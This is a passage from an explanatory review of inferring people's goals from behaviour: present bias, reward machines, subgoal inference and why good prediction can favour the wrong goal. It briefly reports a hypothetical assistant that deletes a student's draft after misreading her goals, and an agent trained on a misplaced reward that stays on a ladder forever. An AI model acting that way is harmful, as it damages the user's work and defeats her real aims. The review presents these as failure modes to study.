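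Skalse and Abate prove that every reward function has an alternative like this in nearly all environments if the person's weight for one step of delay differs from the γ used to judge the best policy. If the weights match for one step but differ at longer delays, the problem still arises in some environments.

The theorem also covers two exponential discounters with different values of γ, and we have already seen that the student's shaped rewards give different predictions once her patience changes. The problem matters more for a procrastinator because anyone who wants to help her usually wants to know what she would do without the bias, and her behaviour alone isn't enough to work that out.

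The theorem also gives the observer no prior knowledge of the rewards. An observer who knows that joining costs 1 and that leaving is worth 0 can reject the altered rewards immediately. If the woman is naïve and β is 1, this observer can then work out everything else. Let e be the reward for exercising and B the benefit. With enough records, her choices give two equations:

e + B/2 = −1 (as a member)

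−1 + e/2 + B/3 = 1 (before joining)

The only solution is e = −16 and B = 30. An observer couldn't determine both values from an exponential discounter's choices, because her decisions to join and to exercise both depend on the same sum, e + γB. The bias helps the observer here because it makes the woman weigh the exercise against the benefit differently at different times.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found similar effects in simulations of people acting in random environments with ten states. The simulations covered eight types of departure from perfect rationality, including softmax noise, short horizons and hyperbolic discounting, and the observer knew the type and strength of each. For seven of the eight types, the observer inferred the rewards better at one or more strengths than from perfectly rational behaviour, though many other strengths made the inference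 worse.

Their driving simulation shows how a bias can make goals easier to infer. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under all four reward functions they tried, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one she had. When she planned only three steps ahead, a strong preference for speed led her to overtake by going off the road. The observer could then learn roughly half of what there was to know about her reward function.

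If the observer wrongly assumed softmax choice, the results were often very poor, sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In many cases, the observer did much better than with softmax if it assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength, or mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

The experiments used simulated people in small environments and didn't involve long runs of costs before a reward. When the costs come first, short-sightedness can hide the goal completely. The student who looks one step ahead quits on the first night whatever the exam is worth to her, so even an observer with a perfect model of her bias couldn't tell how much she wants to pass.

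### Estimating how strong the bias is

Economists who try to estimate the bias usually replace the hyperbolic weights with simpler weights of 1, bγ, bγ², bγ³ and so on. The factor b, called the *present bias*, reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate. Duke University's lecture slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) follow the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin in distinguishing three cases. A time-consistent person has b = 1. A sophisticated person has b below 1 and knows it, while a naïve person has b below 1 but is mistaken about how she will choose later.

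The student's three nights show why b is hard to estimate. Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1 and quitting is worth 0.

| | Present-biased student | Time-consistent student |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias, b | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reward for a night of study | −1 | −0.55 |
| Value of the exam | 10 | 4.5 |
| Margin for studying on night 1 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Margin for studying on night 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Margin for studying on night 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

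The two students make each choice with the same probability, and would still do so if the course had more nights. An observer who assumes that b is 1 gets the signs right but infers less than half of what the present-biased student hopes to gain. If the observer knows from other evidence that a night of study costs her exactly 1, only b = 0.5 and an exam worth 10 fit her choices.

Leaving a task until the deadline does not show that a person is present-biased, although some economists have used late completion as a sign of it. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that a time-consistent person may also finish late if the task is harder on some days than on others. She may wait for an easy day, but she will accept a harder one as the deadline approaches because she has fewer chances left.

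They assume that each day's payoff from doing the task comes from the same distribution, which the observer doesn't know. They prove that the probability of a person finishing on a given day, if she hasn't already, never falls as the deadline approaches, whether or not she is biased. They also prove a partial converse. If this probability never falls, then for any values of b and γ, some distribution of payoffs fits her behaviour, provided she is either sophisticated or fully naïve, so even with unlimited records the observer can't rule out any degree of present bias.

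In one of their examples, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One is time-consistent, and the other has a b of 0.8 and knows it. The hassle of paying also varies a little differently for each. Their chances of paying differ by less than 0.5% on any day, and both have about a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they haven't already paid.

An observer can still get a definite estimate by assuming a particular distribution, but the estimate will depend on the assumption. Heidhues and Strack consider a time-consistent person who has five days to finish a task and whose payoffs are spread evenly over a range. The observer knows the person's exact probability of finishing on each day, the correct γ, and the correct mean and variance of the payoffs. The true value of b is 1, but the observer's estimate is about 0.82 if they assume a normal distribution, 0.76 if they assume a logistic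 distribution (the form behind softmax choice), and 0.56 if they assume an extreme-value distribution. An observer who accepted 0.56 would think that a delayed payoff had to be about 1.8 times as large as it really needs to be to justify the same effort today.

The simulation of Alice avoids this difficulty by fixing the cost of work at 1 every day. If she had been waiting for a free afternoon, an observer who allowed for hyperbolic discounting but not for varying costs might have taken her for a procrastinator. That would still be a smaller mistake than concluding that she didn't care about the paper.

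Where observation fails, Heidhues and Strack suggest asking people each day what they would pay to have someone else do the task for them. As the days run out, the value of waiting falls quickly if the person is waiting for an easy day, and more slowly if she is impatient. In their example, twenty days of such answers are enough to estimate b closely if the observer already knows γ, but five days are not.

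Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, is more optimistic but makes stronger assumptions. Tsubota proves that when a person has a deadline, an observer can recover b, γ and the rewards from how her choices change over time. The proof requires softmax noise, rewards that stay the same from period to period, and a person who knows how her actions affect what happens next. The observer must also find pairs of actions with the same immediate reward.

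Tsubota has to assume that the person is sophisticated, because choices don't directly show what people expect of their future selves. According to Tsubota, Fang and Wang published the first analysis of this kind in 2015, but Abbring and Daljord later refuted its identification results.

### Specifying the bias or learning it from data

All these estimates assume that present bias is the right explanation. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she misjudged how long the work would take. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. They add that an assistant that believed this might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

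Impulsive choices also have rival explanations. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2018) models a person as having two decision-making systems and adapts an IRL algorithm to infer that person's goals.

Since nobody has a full list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how people turn rewards into actions. This is impossible without further assumptions. Any behaviour fits any reward function if the person might act that way whatever she wants. Her behaviour also fits equally well whether she is maximising a reward function or minimising its negative.

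They therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer already knows her rewards in some of the tasks or that she is close to rational. They trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people on 14-by-14 grids, then used it to infer rewards. They scored each method by how much of the available reward an agent would collect if it planned with the inferred rewards.

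For noisy, naïve hyperbolic discounters, the network scored 98.5% after training on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, compared with 77.3% for the same kind of network when it assumed softmax choice. The results for sophisticated discounters were similar. But the network planned only approximately, and when the simulated people were perfectly rational, it scored about 87%, compared with 98.1% for an exact model of them. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

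Shah and colleagues' detailed results are less discouraging about hyperbolic discounters. The exact model, which assumes near-perfect rationality, scored only 47.7% on the noisy, naïve ones. For long-term goals, finding training data is the harder problem, because no observer has thousands of records of people pursuing careers or saving for houses in which the payoffs are already known. Without known rewards, the method depended on starting from a rational planner, and when Shah and colleagues removed that starting point, the average score fell to about 3% or less. Inferring goals was also easier in the grids than it would be for a costs-first plan, because an observer of the grids could do well just by noticing where people ended up, while someone who abandons a plan never reaches the place she was aiming for.

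Later researchers have tried a middle course, specifying the form of a limitation and inferring its strength from behaviour. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both people's goals and the limit on their planning time. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate how people's attention to some objects over others affects everyday tasks such as driving to work.

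This middle course works better for abandoned plans than learning the bias from scratch, because it needs far less data and Chan and colleagues found that a roughly correct model is often good enough. The observer should consider several explanations, such as present bias, misjudged effort and waiting for an easier day, and look for behaviour that distinguishes them. Repeated attempts are especially useful for this. Suppose a woman joins the gym three Januaries in a row and leaves each time. On the earlier assumptions, if the observer allows only for exponential discounting, each attempt raises by a factor of 16,000 the odds that the benefit is worth 0 to her rather than 30. Under the naïve hyperbolic model, the three attempts together raise the odds that she wants it by a factor of about eight. If she doesn't join in the fourth year, she may have lost interest, or she may have learned that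 she won't go.

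## Representing the goal: a single payoff, subgoals or rules over the history

After choosing a model of someone's patience and lapses, an observer still has to decide what form that person's goal can take. So far, the student's goal has been a reward for one state, the exam. This worked because her states included how many nights she had studied, which a real record may leave out.

Suppose the observer sees only where a student spends each evening: three times at the library, then once in the exam hall. Anyone may enter the hall, but only someone who has studied on three evenings can pass. If the reward depends only on place, the hall has the same value whether or not she has studied. If that value were 10, her best plan would be to go straight there. To explain why she doesn't, the observer has to make the library rewarding, so studying looks like a pleasure only because of how the reward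 function was written. Even then, the model gives her the same chance of leaving the library every evening, because nothing in it changes between the first evening and the third.

A *reward machine* supplies the missing memory. It is a small set of stages, with rules for which events move the agent from one stage to another and what each event is worth at each stage. The student's machine has four stages before the exam:

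| Evenings studied so far | Reward for another evening of study | Reward for entering the exam hall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 10 |

A simpler option is to split the task into a fixed sequence of subgoals and give each one rewards of its own.

### Splitting a task into subgoals

Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, developed hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning, a method for robots that infers subgoals from a few demonstrations. Each demonstration is a list of measurements over time, such as a car's position, angle and speed. Within one phase of a task, a single linear rule roughly predicts the next measurements from the current ones. The algorithm fits a mixture of such rules to short stretches of the demonstrations and marks each moment when the best-fitting rule changes. It then groups marks from different demonstrations that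 lie close together in place and time, and each group becomes a subgoal.

Next, the algorithm adds a yes-or-no flag to the state for each subgoal. A flag turns on when the agent reaches that subgoal, but only if the previous flag is already on. Finally, the algorithm fits the rewards by *maximum entropy IRL*, which models the probability of a whole course of action as proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of the measurements and the flags, so it can depend on which subgoals the agent has already reached.

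Krishnan and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to park between two others. From five demonstrations, the algorithm found two subgoals, positioning the car and turning it before reversing. A learning agent that practised with the inferred rewards parked 93% of the time after 1,250 attempts, compared with 60% for a baseline without subgoals and 17% for a program that copied the demonstrations. When the car could not observe its own speed, the method reached 86% after 2,000 attempts and the alternatives stayed below 10%. Because the agent knew which phase it was in, it could tell whether to pull forward or back up from the same spot.

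The method did worse in two tasks that Krishnan and colleagues built as counter-examples. In a maze with only one route, the extra flags slowed learning by 60%. In a pinball game, the algorithm found too many subgoals because every bounce started a new kind of motion. A long run of dull work would probably produce too few subgoals. Ninety-nine similar days at a desk contain no change of motion, so the algorithm might treat them all as one phase.

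These results also provide little evidence about how to find an unknown goal. Krishnan and colleagues assume that the true reward, a signal that the robot has succeeded, is already known. They look for subgoals because a robot learns slowly when that signal comes only at the end. A reward for getting the car into position helps the robot learn faster, even though that position has no value in itself.

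### Learning the stages from behaviour

A fixed sequence doesn't suit tasks that people can complete in more than one way, such as collecting the coffee and the mail in either order. In *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) learn a reward machine instead. They assume the observer has a labelling function that identifies events such as "at the coffee machine" or "at the office".

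Their algorithm first searches for the stages, up to a set maximum number, that leave the fewest possibilities for what happens next. In the student's record, "library" is sometimes followed by "library" and sometimes by "exam hall". Without memory, each evening at the library has two possible successors and adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the score the algorithm tries to minimise, for a total of 2.08 over three evenings. If the stages count her evenings, each has only one possible successor and the score is 0. The algorithm then adds the stages to the demonstrations and uses maximum entropy IRL to fit a reward for each event at each stage.

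Saqur and colleagues tested their method in a simulated office of 108 cells. Two standard IRL methods learned to reach a single location but failed on all four tasks with conditions: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and visiting four locations in order. Saqur and colleagues' method learned all of them. With a simulated robot arm that had to touch coloured balls, it learned three of four tasks and failed on the hardest, whose correct machine has seven stages.

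The machine it learned for delivering both coffee and mail shows a problem with this approach. The true task gives a reward of 1 when both have reached the office and nothing before that. The learned machine gives 0.80 just for fetching the coffee. It also has six stages instead of four, and it first changes stage at location D, which the expert passes on the way to the coffee. The search for stages uses only which events predict which others, so it can't distinguish a requirement of the task from an event that happens to occur along the expert's route.

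An observer can also find the stages by asking questions. In Memarian, Xu and colleagues' *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the algorithm proposes sequences of subgoals, and a demonstrator tries each one and reports whether it completed the task. For complicated tasks, such as long sequences in which some subgoals recur, the resulting policy was at least nine times as likely to succeed as the alternatives. Because the demonstrator also tries sequences that fail, the answers can reveal that a step like crossing D is unnecessary. But someone has to recognise success, and an observer who doesn't know what a person wants can't do that for her.

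*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) gives a method for inferring a reward machine from an agent's choices alone. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different stages of the machine. The algorithm collects all such pairs and uses a logic solver to find the machine with the fewest stages that separates the histories in each pair. It then fits rewards to that machine. The result is guaranteed to produce the same behaviour as the true machine if the observer knows the agent's choice probabilities after every history up to a length equal to the number of places times the square of the maximum number of stages.

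This length is far more than some tasks need. For a patrol of four rooms on a grid of 16 cells, the formula gives 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but histories of six steps were enough. For a plan of 99 working days with three places and 100 stages, it gives 30,000 steps. If the observer could see a measure of progress, such as a savings balance, they could read the stage directly and wouldn't need the calculation.

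Costs-first plans pose a further difficulty because people determined to finish act in nearly the same way at every stage. The student studies with probability 0.998 on the second night and 0.9997 on the third. In 2,000 records of each night, the observer would expect her to quit about four times on the second and less than once on the third. Shehab and colleagues assume that the observer knows such probabilities exactly and leave the effects of limited data for later work.

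One of their examples shows that even exact probabilities may not distinguish success from failure. A robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, avoiding a forbidden arrangement on the way. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 forever. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. Either way, its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random. More than 1,000 machines with up to four stages fitted its behaviour. The smallest had three stages and treated success and failure as the same stage. An observer of the student could have the same trouble if the student relaxes after the exam whether or not she passes.

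More recent work reports similar benefits from keeping track of stages. *GORDON* (2026) learns rewards for robots from demonstrations without recorded actions, and finds that a single reward for the full task is generally not enough when the task is long. Some of the alternatives it tested could open a drawer or a box but not finish the job. *SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks* (2025) addresses imperfect demonstrations of long competitive tasks, and claims to be the first IRL method designed for them. These methods may make it easier to train machines on long tasks, but completing a task the researchers chose does not test whether a method can discover what a person is working towards.

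### Planning towards each candidate goal

An observer who can list some possible goals doesn't need to search over every reward function. In *inverse planning*, the observer works out how the agent would act in pursuit of each goal and compares this with what the agent did. The calculation is the Bayesian one from earlier, with a goal in place of the reward function.

Suppose the student either wants to pass the exam or is just keeping a friend company, and the friend comes to the library only on the first two nights. If both goals explain those nights equally well, the evidence for one over the other comes from the third. She studies that night with probability 0.9997 if she wants to pass and 0.27 if she came for her friend, so seeing her study multiplies the odds that she wants to pass by 3.7.

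*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses a softmax choice rule to calculate the probability of each action and a planning program to find the most efficient route to each goal. Its prior makes nearby goals more likely than distant ones, which is sensible when someone is walking around a room but makes the end of a long plan harder to infer. Suppose a student studies for three nights and then sits an exam. If each extra step halves a goal's prior probability, "finish the third night" starts out twice as likely as "sit the exam", which is one step later. Every action up to the end of the third night serves both goals, so observing her study may do nothing to correct the prior.

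Softmax choice also treats people as if they had worked out the whole plan and then made occasional mistakes in carrying it out. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan only part of the way. At the start, the agent draws a random limit on how many states it will consider. It searches for a route to its goal, favouring states that seem close to it, and stops when it reaches the limit. It then follows the partial plan to the most promising state it found and searches again from there.

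The algorithm keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each new observation, it extends only plans that have run out or don't cover the current state, then gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the observation. It drops guesses with little weight but can bring back a discarded goal if the agent later seems to head towards it.

In one task used by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an agent has to collect keys and open doors to reach one of three gems. It uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realising that it needs two more keys, and gets stuck. Their algorithm still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. In another case, the agent picks up one key on its way to the blue gem, then has to turn back for the key to the second door. A softmax model treats the return trip as an ordinary mistake and still favours the wrong gem,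 while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model switches to the blue one. Across ten routes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, their model's guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of eight human volunteers, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL.

They also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the agent's actions:

| Task | Possible goals | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL given the agents' routes in advance |
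|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did badly in the larger tasks mainly because its calculations had not converged. When it was given the agents' routes in advance, which a real observer wouldn't have, it was the more accurate method in every task. The comparison therefore supports partial planning mostly as a way to save computing time. The evidence that partial planning describes people better comes from the small study with volunteers.

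The model's treatment of foresight is its most useful feature for costs-first plans. Unlike the student who looks one step ahead and quits, a student who plans only one night at a time but has a rough idea of how far away the exam is would study tonight because it brings her closer. Her lack of plans for tomorrow therefore doesn't have to mean that she has no distant goal. However, the agents in these experiments have already committed to a goal and never consider whether it is worth the cost, so the model can infer which goal someone has but not how much she would give up for it.

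Inverse planning also fails if the true goal is missing from the list of candidate goals. The algorithm in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) proposes goals during inference. For example, when someone spelling a word with lettered blocks puts "i" on top of "n", it proposes "pink". A night of study would suggest an exam to most observers, but the early steps of other long plans may fit goals that nobody thinks to propose.

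### Mistaking a step for the goal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the inferred goals as final, although people pursue many goals only as steps towards others. Mistaking a step for a final goal is the main risk of inferring subgoals for a costs-first plan. Suppose the observer assumes that the student gets a reward of 9 for finishing the third night and nothing for the exam. Studying that night is then worth −1 + 9 = 8 to her, the same as when the exam is worth 10. Her margins on the first two nights are still 4.58 and 6.2. This is potential shaping again, with the payoff moved one step earlier, so the observer can't detect the mistake from any record of the same three nights.

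This would matter a great deal if a system used the inferred rewards to help her. Suppose the school lets her postpone the exam and repeat the last night of study as often as she likes. Under her true rewards, sitting the exam is worth 10 and waiting is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so she should sit it. If every repetition counts as finishing the third night, the inferred rewards assign 8 to each one. Repeating the night forever is then worth 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80, so the system never advises her to sit the exam.

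A reward machine can prevent this loop by rewarding the third night only once, but the system would still have the wrong goal. If the exam had an entry fee worth 1 to her, the student would pay it, since 9 is still better than 0. The system would advise her to stay at home, because it treats her goal as already achieved.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small misplaced reward can do this kind of damage. Its example has three states: a resting state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1 per step, and an end with a large reward. The agent can stay at the means indefinitely. After reaching the end, it returns to the resting state, where it usually has to wait a long time for another chance.

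Suppose the end is worth 10 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the resting state at each step. Going round the cycle then earns it an average of about 0.09 per step. If an observer wrongly gives the means a reward of 0.5, staying there appears to earn 0.5 per step and the cycle only about 0.10. An agent trained on these rewards would stay at the means forever and actually earn −1 per step, the worst possible average. Any inferred reward above about 0.1 for the means has the same effect.

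They trace the mistake to a mismatch like the one with short clips, in which people consider where a step leads but the algorithm counts only the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons that each involve single steps from the same state and together connect all the states, the inferred reward for a state equals the whole value of being there, apart from a constant. For the student, the state just before the exam would therefore look rewarding in itself.

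Marklund and colleagues have theorems about the harm only for the three-state example, but they point to a similar case in a 2018 experiment. An agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from rewards inferred from human feedback. It had to climb a ladder and get a key to finish the level, but the inferred rewards were high at the top of the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung and never went for the key. They expect trouble wherever the end is hard to revisit and the means is unpleasant but easy to repeat. Many costs-first plans fit that description. For example, a student can study on any night but may sit a particular exam only once.

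The observer needs to know what the third night makes possible before recognising it as a means. If only students who complete three nights may sit the exam, the observer has reason to suspect that the student is studying for the exam's sake, though she could also enjoy the work. Records from after the exam also help. If she wanted to finish evenings of study for their own sake, she would still have a reason to go on, so if she stops as soon as she has passed, the evenings were probably a means. She might also stop because she is tired, so the observer should look at what she does after a rest.

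Seeing different routes to the same end also helps an observer tell a goal from a step towards it. If Saqur and colleagues' expert had started from several places in the office, some of its routes to the coffee would probably have missed D, and the algorithm would have had less reason to make D a stage. Similarly, if some students prepare at the library and others at home, but all turn up for the exam, the observer has little reason to think the library is what they want. When all the students have to take the same steps, the observer can offer them a shortcut to the exam and see whether they still study.

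Until such evidence is available, the observer can record the stages as progress without treating them as things the student wants. Potential shaping does this by subtracting the credit for a stage when she leaves it. If finishing the third night brings her to a state with a potential of 10, postponing the exam to study again has a shaped reward of −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −2, while sitting it has a shaped reward of 0. A system using these rewards would get a signal before the exam and would still advise her to sit it. But this works only if the observer has already decided that the exam is the goal.

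## Fitting the model, and why good prediction can favour the wrong goal

Observers usually fit a model of someone's patience, lapses and goal to predict her recorded actions as well as possible, and they choose between rival models by the same standard. Potential shaping shows that rewards with different goals can predict those actions equally well. Steinhardt and Evans worried that the wrong goal might even predict them better than the right one.

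### Ninety-nine days of boring work

In their example, a person does 99 days of boring work for a payoff on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks expects her to keep working, and is right on 99 of the 100 days. An observer who understood her goal, and how the tasks lead to it, would be right every day. But if this second observer made small mistakes about how she pursues the goal and got two days wrong, the first observer's predictions would be more accurate.

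Counting correct predictions ignores how confident they were, so most fitting methods use the *log score*. A model's loss is the sum of −ln p over the record, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to each action she took. An action given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.61. If one model's loss is x nats higher than another's, the record is eˣ times less likely under the first model.

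Suppose the enjoyment model gives work a probability of 0.99 every day. On day 100 she collects her payoff instead of working, which the model thought had a 1% chance. Its loss is

99 × (−ln 0.99) − ln 0.01 = 5.60 nats

Suppose also that the goal model gives her action on day 100 a probability of 0.99. It then beats the enjoyment model only if it gives work a probability above about 0.945 on each earlier day.

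A model with the right goal can easily fall short of this. Suppose she has to work on all 99 days to reach the goal, but the observer believes that 90 would be enough. The goal model then predicts nine days off and gives work a probability of 90/99, or 0.909, each day. Its loss is 9.45 nats, so the record is about 47 times as likely under the enjoyment model. If the observer had believed that 95 days were enough, the record would have been about 4.5 times as likely under the goal model. A wrong discount factor can also make the wrong goal fit better.

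Longer plans leave the goal model less room for error on each day. For a plan of 1,000 days, if the enjoyment model gives work a probability of 0.999, the goal model has to give it more than about 0.992 to predict better. The goal model's probabilities can imply a total of about five missed days in the shorter plan and about eight in the longer one before it predicts worse than the enjoyment model. This total grows slowly because most of the enjoyment model's loss comes from the last day, and that loss rises only with the logarithm of the plan's length, while the number of days on which the goal model can be slightly wrong rises in proportion to the length.

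These thresholds assume a well-tuned rival. For the 100-day plan, they fall if the enjoyment model is more or less confident than it should be:

| Enjoyment model's daily probability of work | Its loss over 100 days | Probability of work the goal model must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.73 | 0.879 |
| 0.99 | 5.60 | 0.945 |
| 0.999 | 7.01 | 0.932 |
| 0.9999 | 9.22 | 0.911 |

Fitting the enjoyment model to all 100 days gives a best rate of work of 0.99. This overstates how well the model predicts, since nobody could have known before day 100 that there would be exactly one exception. If the observer instead starts by treating every rate as equally likely and learns the rate as the days pass, the enjoyment model's total log loss is ln(100 × 101), or 9.22 nats. It then beats the mistaken goal model by a factor of only about 1.25.

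If the record stops after day 99, however, it shows only work. The enjoyment model can then assign work a probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the goal model can at best fit the record equally well.

### Whether the details reveal the goal

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that this problem arises only in a toy example. A real observer would see how someone studies as well as whether she studies, and a person preparing for an exam probably reads different things from a person reading for pleasure. The right model should then outperform the others by predicting these details.

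The gain from such details can be large. Suppose she picks one of four topics each evening and only two of them are on the exam. The goal model gives those two a probability of 0.5 each, and the enjoyment model gives all four 0.25. If she always picks an exam topic, the goal model gains ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over the enjoyment model every evening. After six evenings, the gain makes up for the goal model's prediction error on the nine days off, and after 99 evenings it reaches 69 nats.

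But a model can learn her reading habits without any reference to an exam. Suppose the enjoyment model gives each topic a probability proportional to one plus the number of evenings she has already spent on it. It soon assigns higher probabilities to the two topics she keeps returning to. If she divides her time evenly between them, the goal model's gain over 99 evenings shrinks from 69 nats to 9.5, which is still enough to favour the goal model. If she spends 69 evenings on one topic and 30 on the other, the goal model's assumption of an even split is also wrong, and its gain shrinks to 1.7 nats, which is too little to favour it. Detailed predictions can therefore improve the goal model's fit, but they can also worsen it if the model is wrong about how people pursue their goals.

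Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable, but they point to a field where similar reasoning failed. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, with phrases nested inside phrases. An *n-gram* model ignores this structure and predicts each word from the few words before it. Researchers expected models with trees to predict text better, but in 2017 the models with the best log scores treated language as a simple sequence. The tree models did worse, or at least never caught on.

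Their explanation is that trees improve predictions only in the uncommon cases where a word depends on others far back in the sentence. Suppose one word in 100 is like this, and a tree model raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.99, a gain of 0.68 nats. The model loses all of that gain if its probabilities for the other 99 words are 0.7% too low. A payoff on day 100 is similarly rare.

Large language models have since overtaken n-gram models, predicting text far better and handling long, nested sentences. Their designers trained large, flexible networks to predict the next piece of text, without building in grammatical trees, and the networks learned whatever grammar they have from the data. A flexible network could likewise learn to predict what happens on day 100 of a plan. The observer would then want to know whether its accuracy shows that it has recovered the goal.

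### What accurate predictors learn

Researchers have studied this question in systems whose rules they know. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that a model which is exactly right about every possible next step has recovered the rules completely. Being almost exactly right guarantees much less. They imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full. Like the enjoyment model, it fails in so few situations that its average accuracy is barely affected.

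The same problem appears in trained networks. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes nearly always predicted legal turns, and 97% of the routes it produced were the shortest possible. But it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated two routes to the same junction as ending in the same place. When the researchers forced a detour at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds.

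A network trained on random wanderings through the streets did much better on most of these tests. This is discouraging for inferring goals, because people carrying out a plan are more like the drivers on shortest routes. They keep taking the one path that works, so their behaviour seldom shows what lies off it.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits had learned the law of gravity. The network explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The formulas were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next, while a model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law. In the board game Othello, networks kept roughly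 as much information about the board as they needed to predict the next move, and often reconstructed a board that was wrong but had the right set of legal moves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure with orbits to dividing space into thousands of separate bins, because this hid which positions were close together. They gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. A network given only the last two positions then encoded the gravitational forces almost perfectly. A network given 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse instead, and it predicted the orbits more accurately because predictions from a long record are less sensitive to noise. An observer who chose between the two networks by their predictions would therefore pick the one that represented the forces less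 well.

An ellipse correctly describes an orbit, so this observer would not be wrong about the planets, whereas someone who mistakes a distant goal for enjoyment is wrong about the person. In both cases, though, the more accurate predictor may lack the quantity the observer is looking for.

Some networks learn more than they need to predict the next step. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers on random walks that had to reach a fixed endpoint after 20 steps. The networks saw at most the first eight steps of each walk, yet their predictions became as accurate as possible. An early stage of each network encoded the walker's position and the number of steps it had taken. This stage was almost the same for walks with different endpoints, and only later stages adapted it to a particular endpoint. Researchers could therefore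 easily read the walker's position from the network, but the endpoint showed up mainly in how the network turned position and time into predictions. Recurrent networks, an older design, predicted equally well without a separate stage of this kind.

*CausalNTP* (2026) finds, on synthetic data, that whether a predictor relies on true causes depends mainly on whether its training data include counterfactuals, which are examples of what would have happened in other circumstances. Records of human plans contain few counterfactuals. A similar dispute has arisen over Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that because Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, it leads towards modelling behaviour without cognition.

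None of these studies tried to infer what a person wants. They support Steinhardt and Evans's caution about relying on predictive accuracy, but not the stronger claim that models that ignore structure will keep predicting better.

### What a mis-specified fit converges to

If every model the observer considers is wrong, then according to a theorem in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, the posterior concentrates, under certain conditions, on the models closest to the truth in *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

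D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the true probability of a record x, and Q(x) is the probability that the model gives it. The divergence is the average amount, in nats, by which the model's loss exceeds that of the true process. Minimising the divergence therefore also minimises the expected loss. With enough records, the observer settles on the best available predictor, whatever it implies about people's goals.

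Suppose everyone in a population follows the 99-day plan, and the observer considers only the enjoyment model at 0.99 and the goal model that expects nine days off. The observer starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the goal model. One person's record reduces those odds to about 21 to 1. After three people's records, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of the enjoyment model. A stronger prior would delay this reversal but not prevent it, unless it ruled out enjoyment altogether.

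Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show by examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* that the theorem needs more than a prior that covers the closest model. Their main results concern independent observations from a single distribution. One person's successive days do not fit this description because each step changes her situation, so it is safer to treat each person's whole record as one observation.

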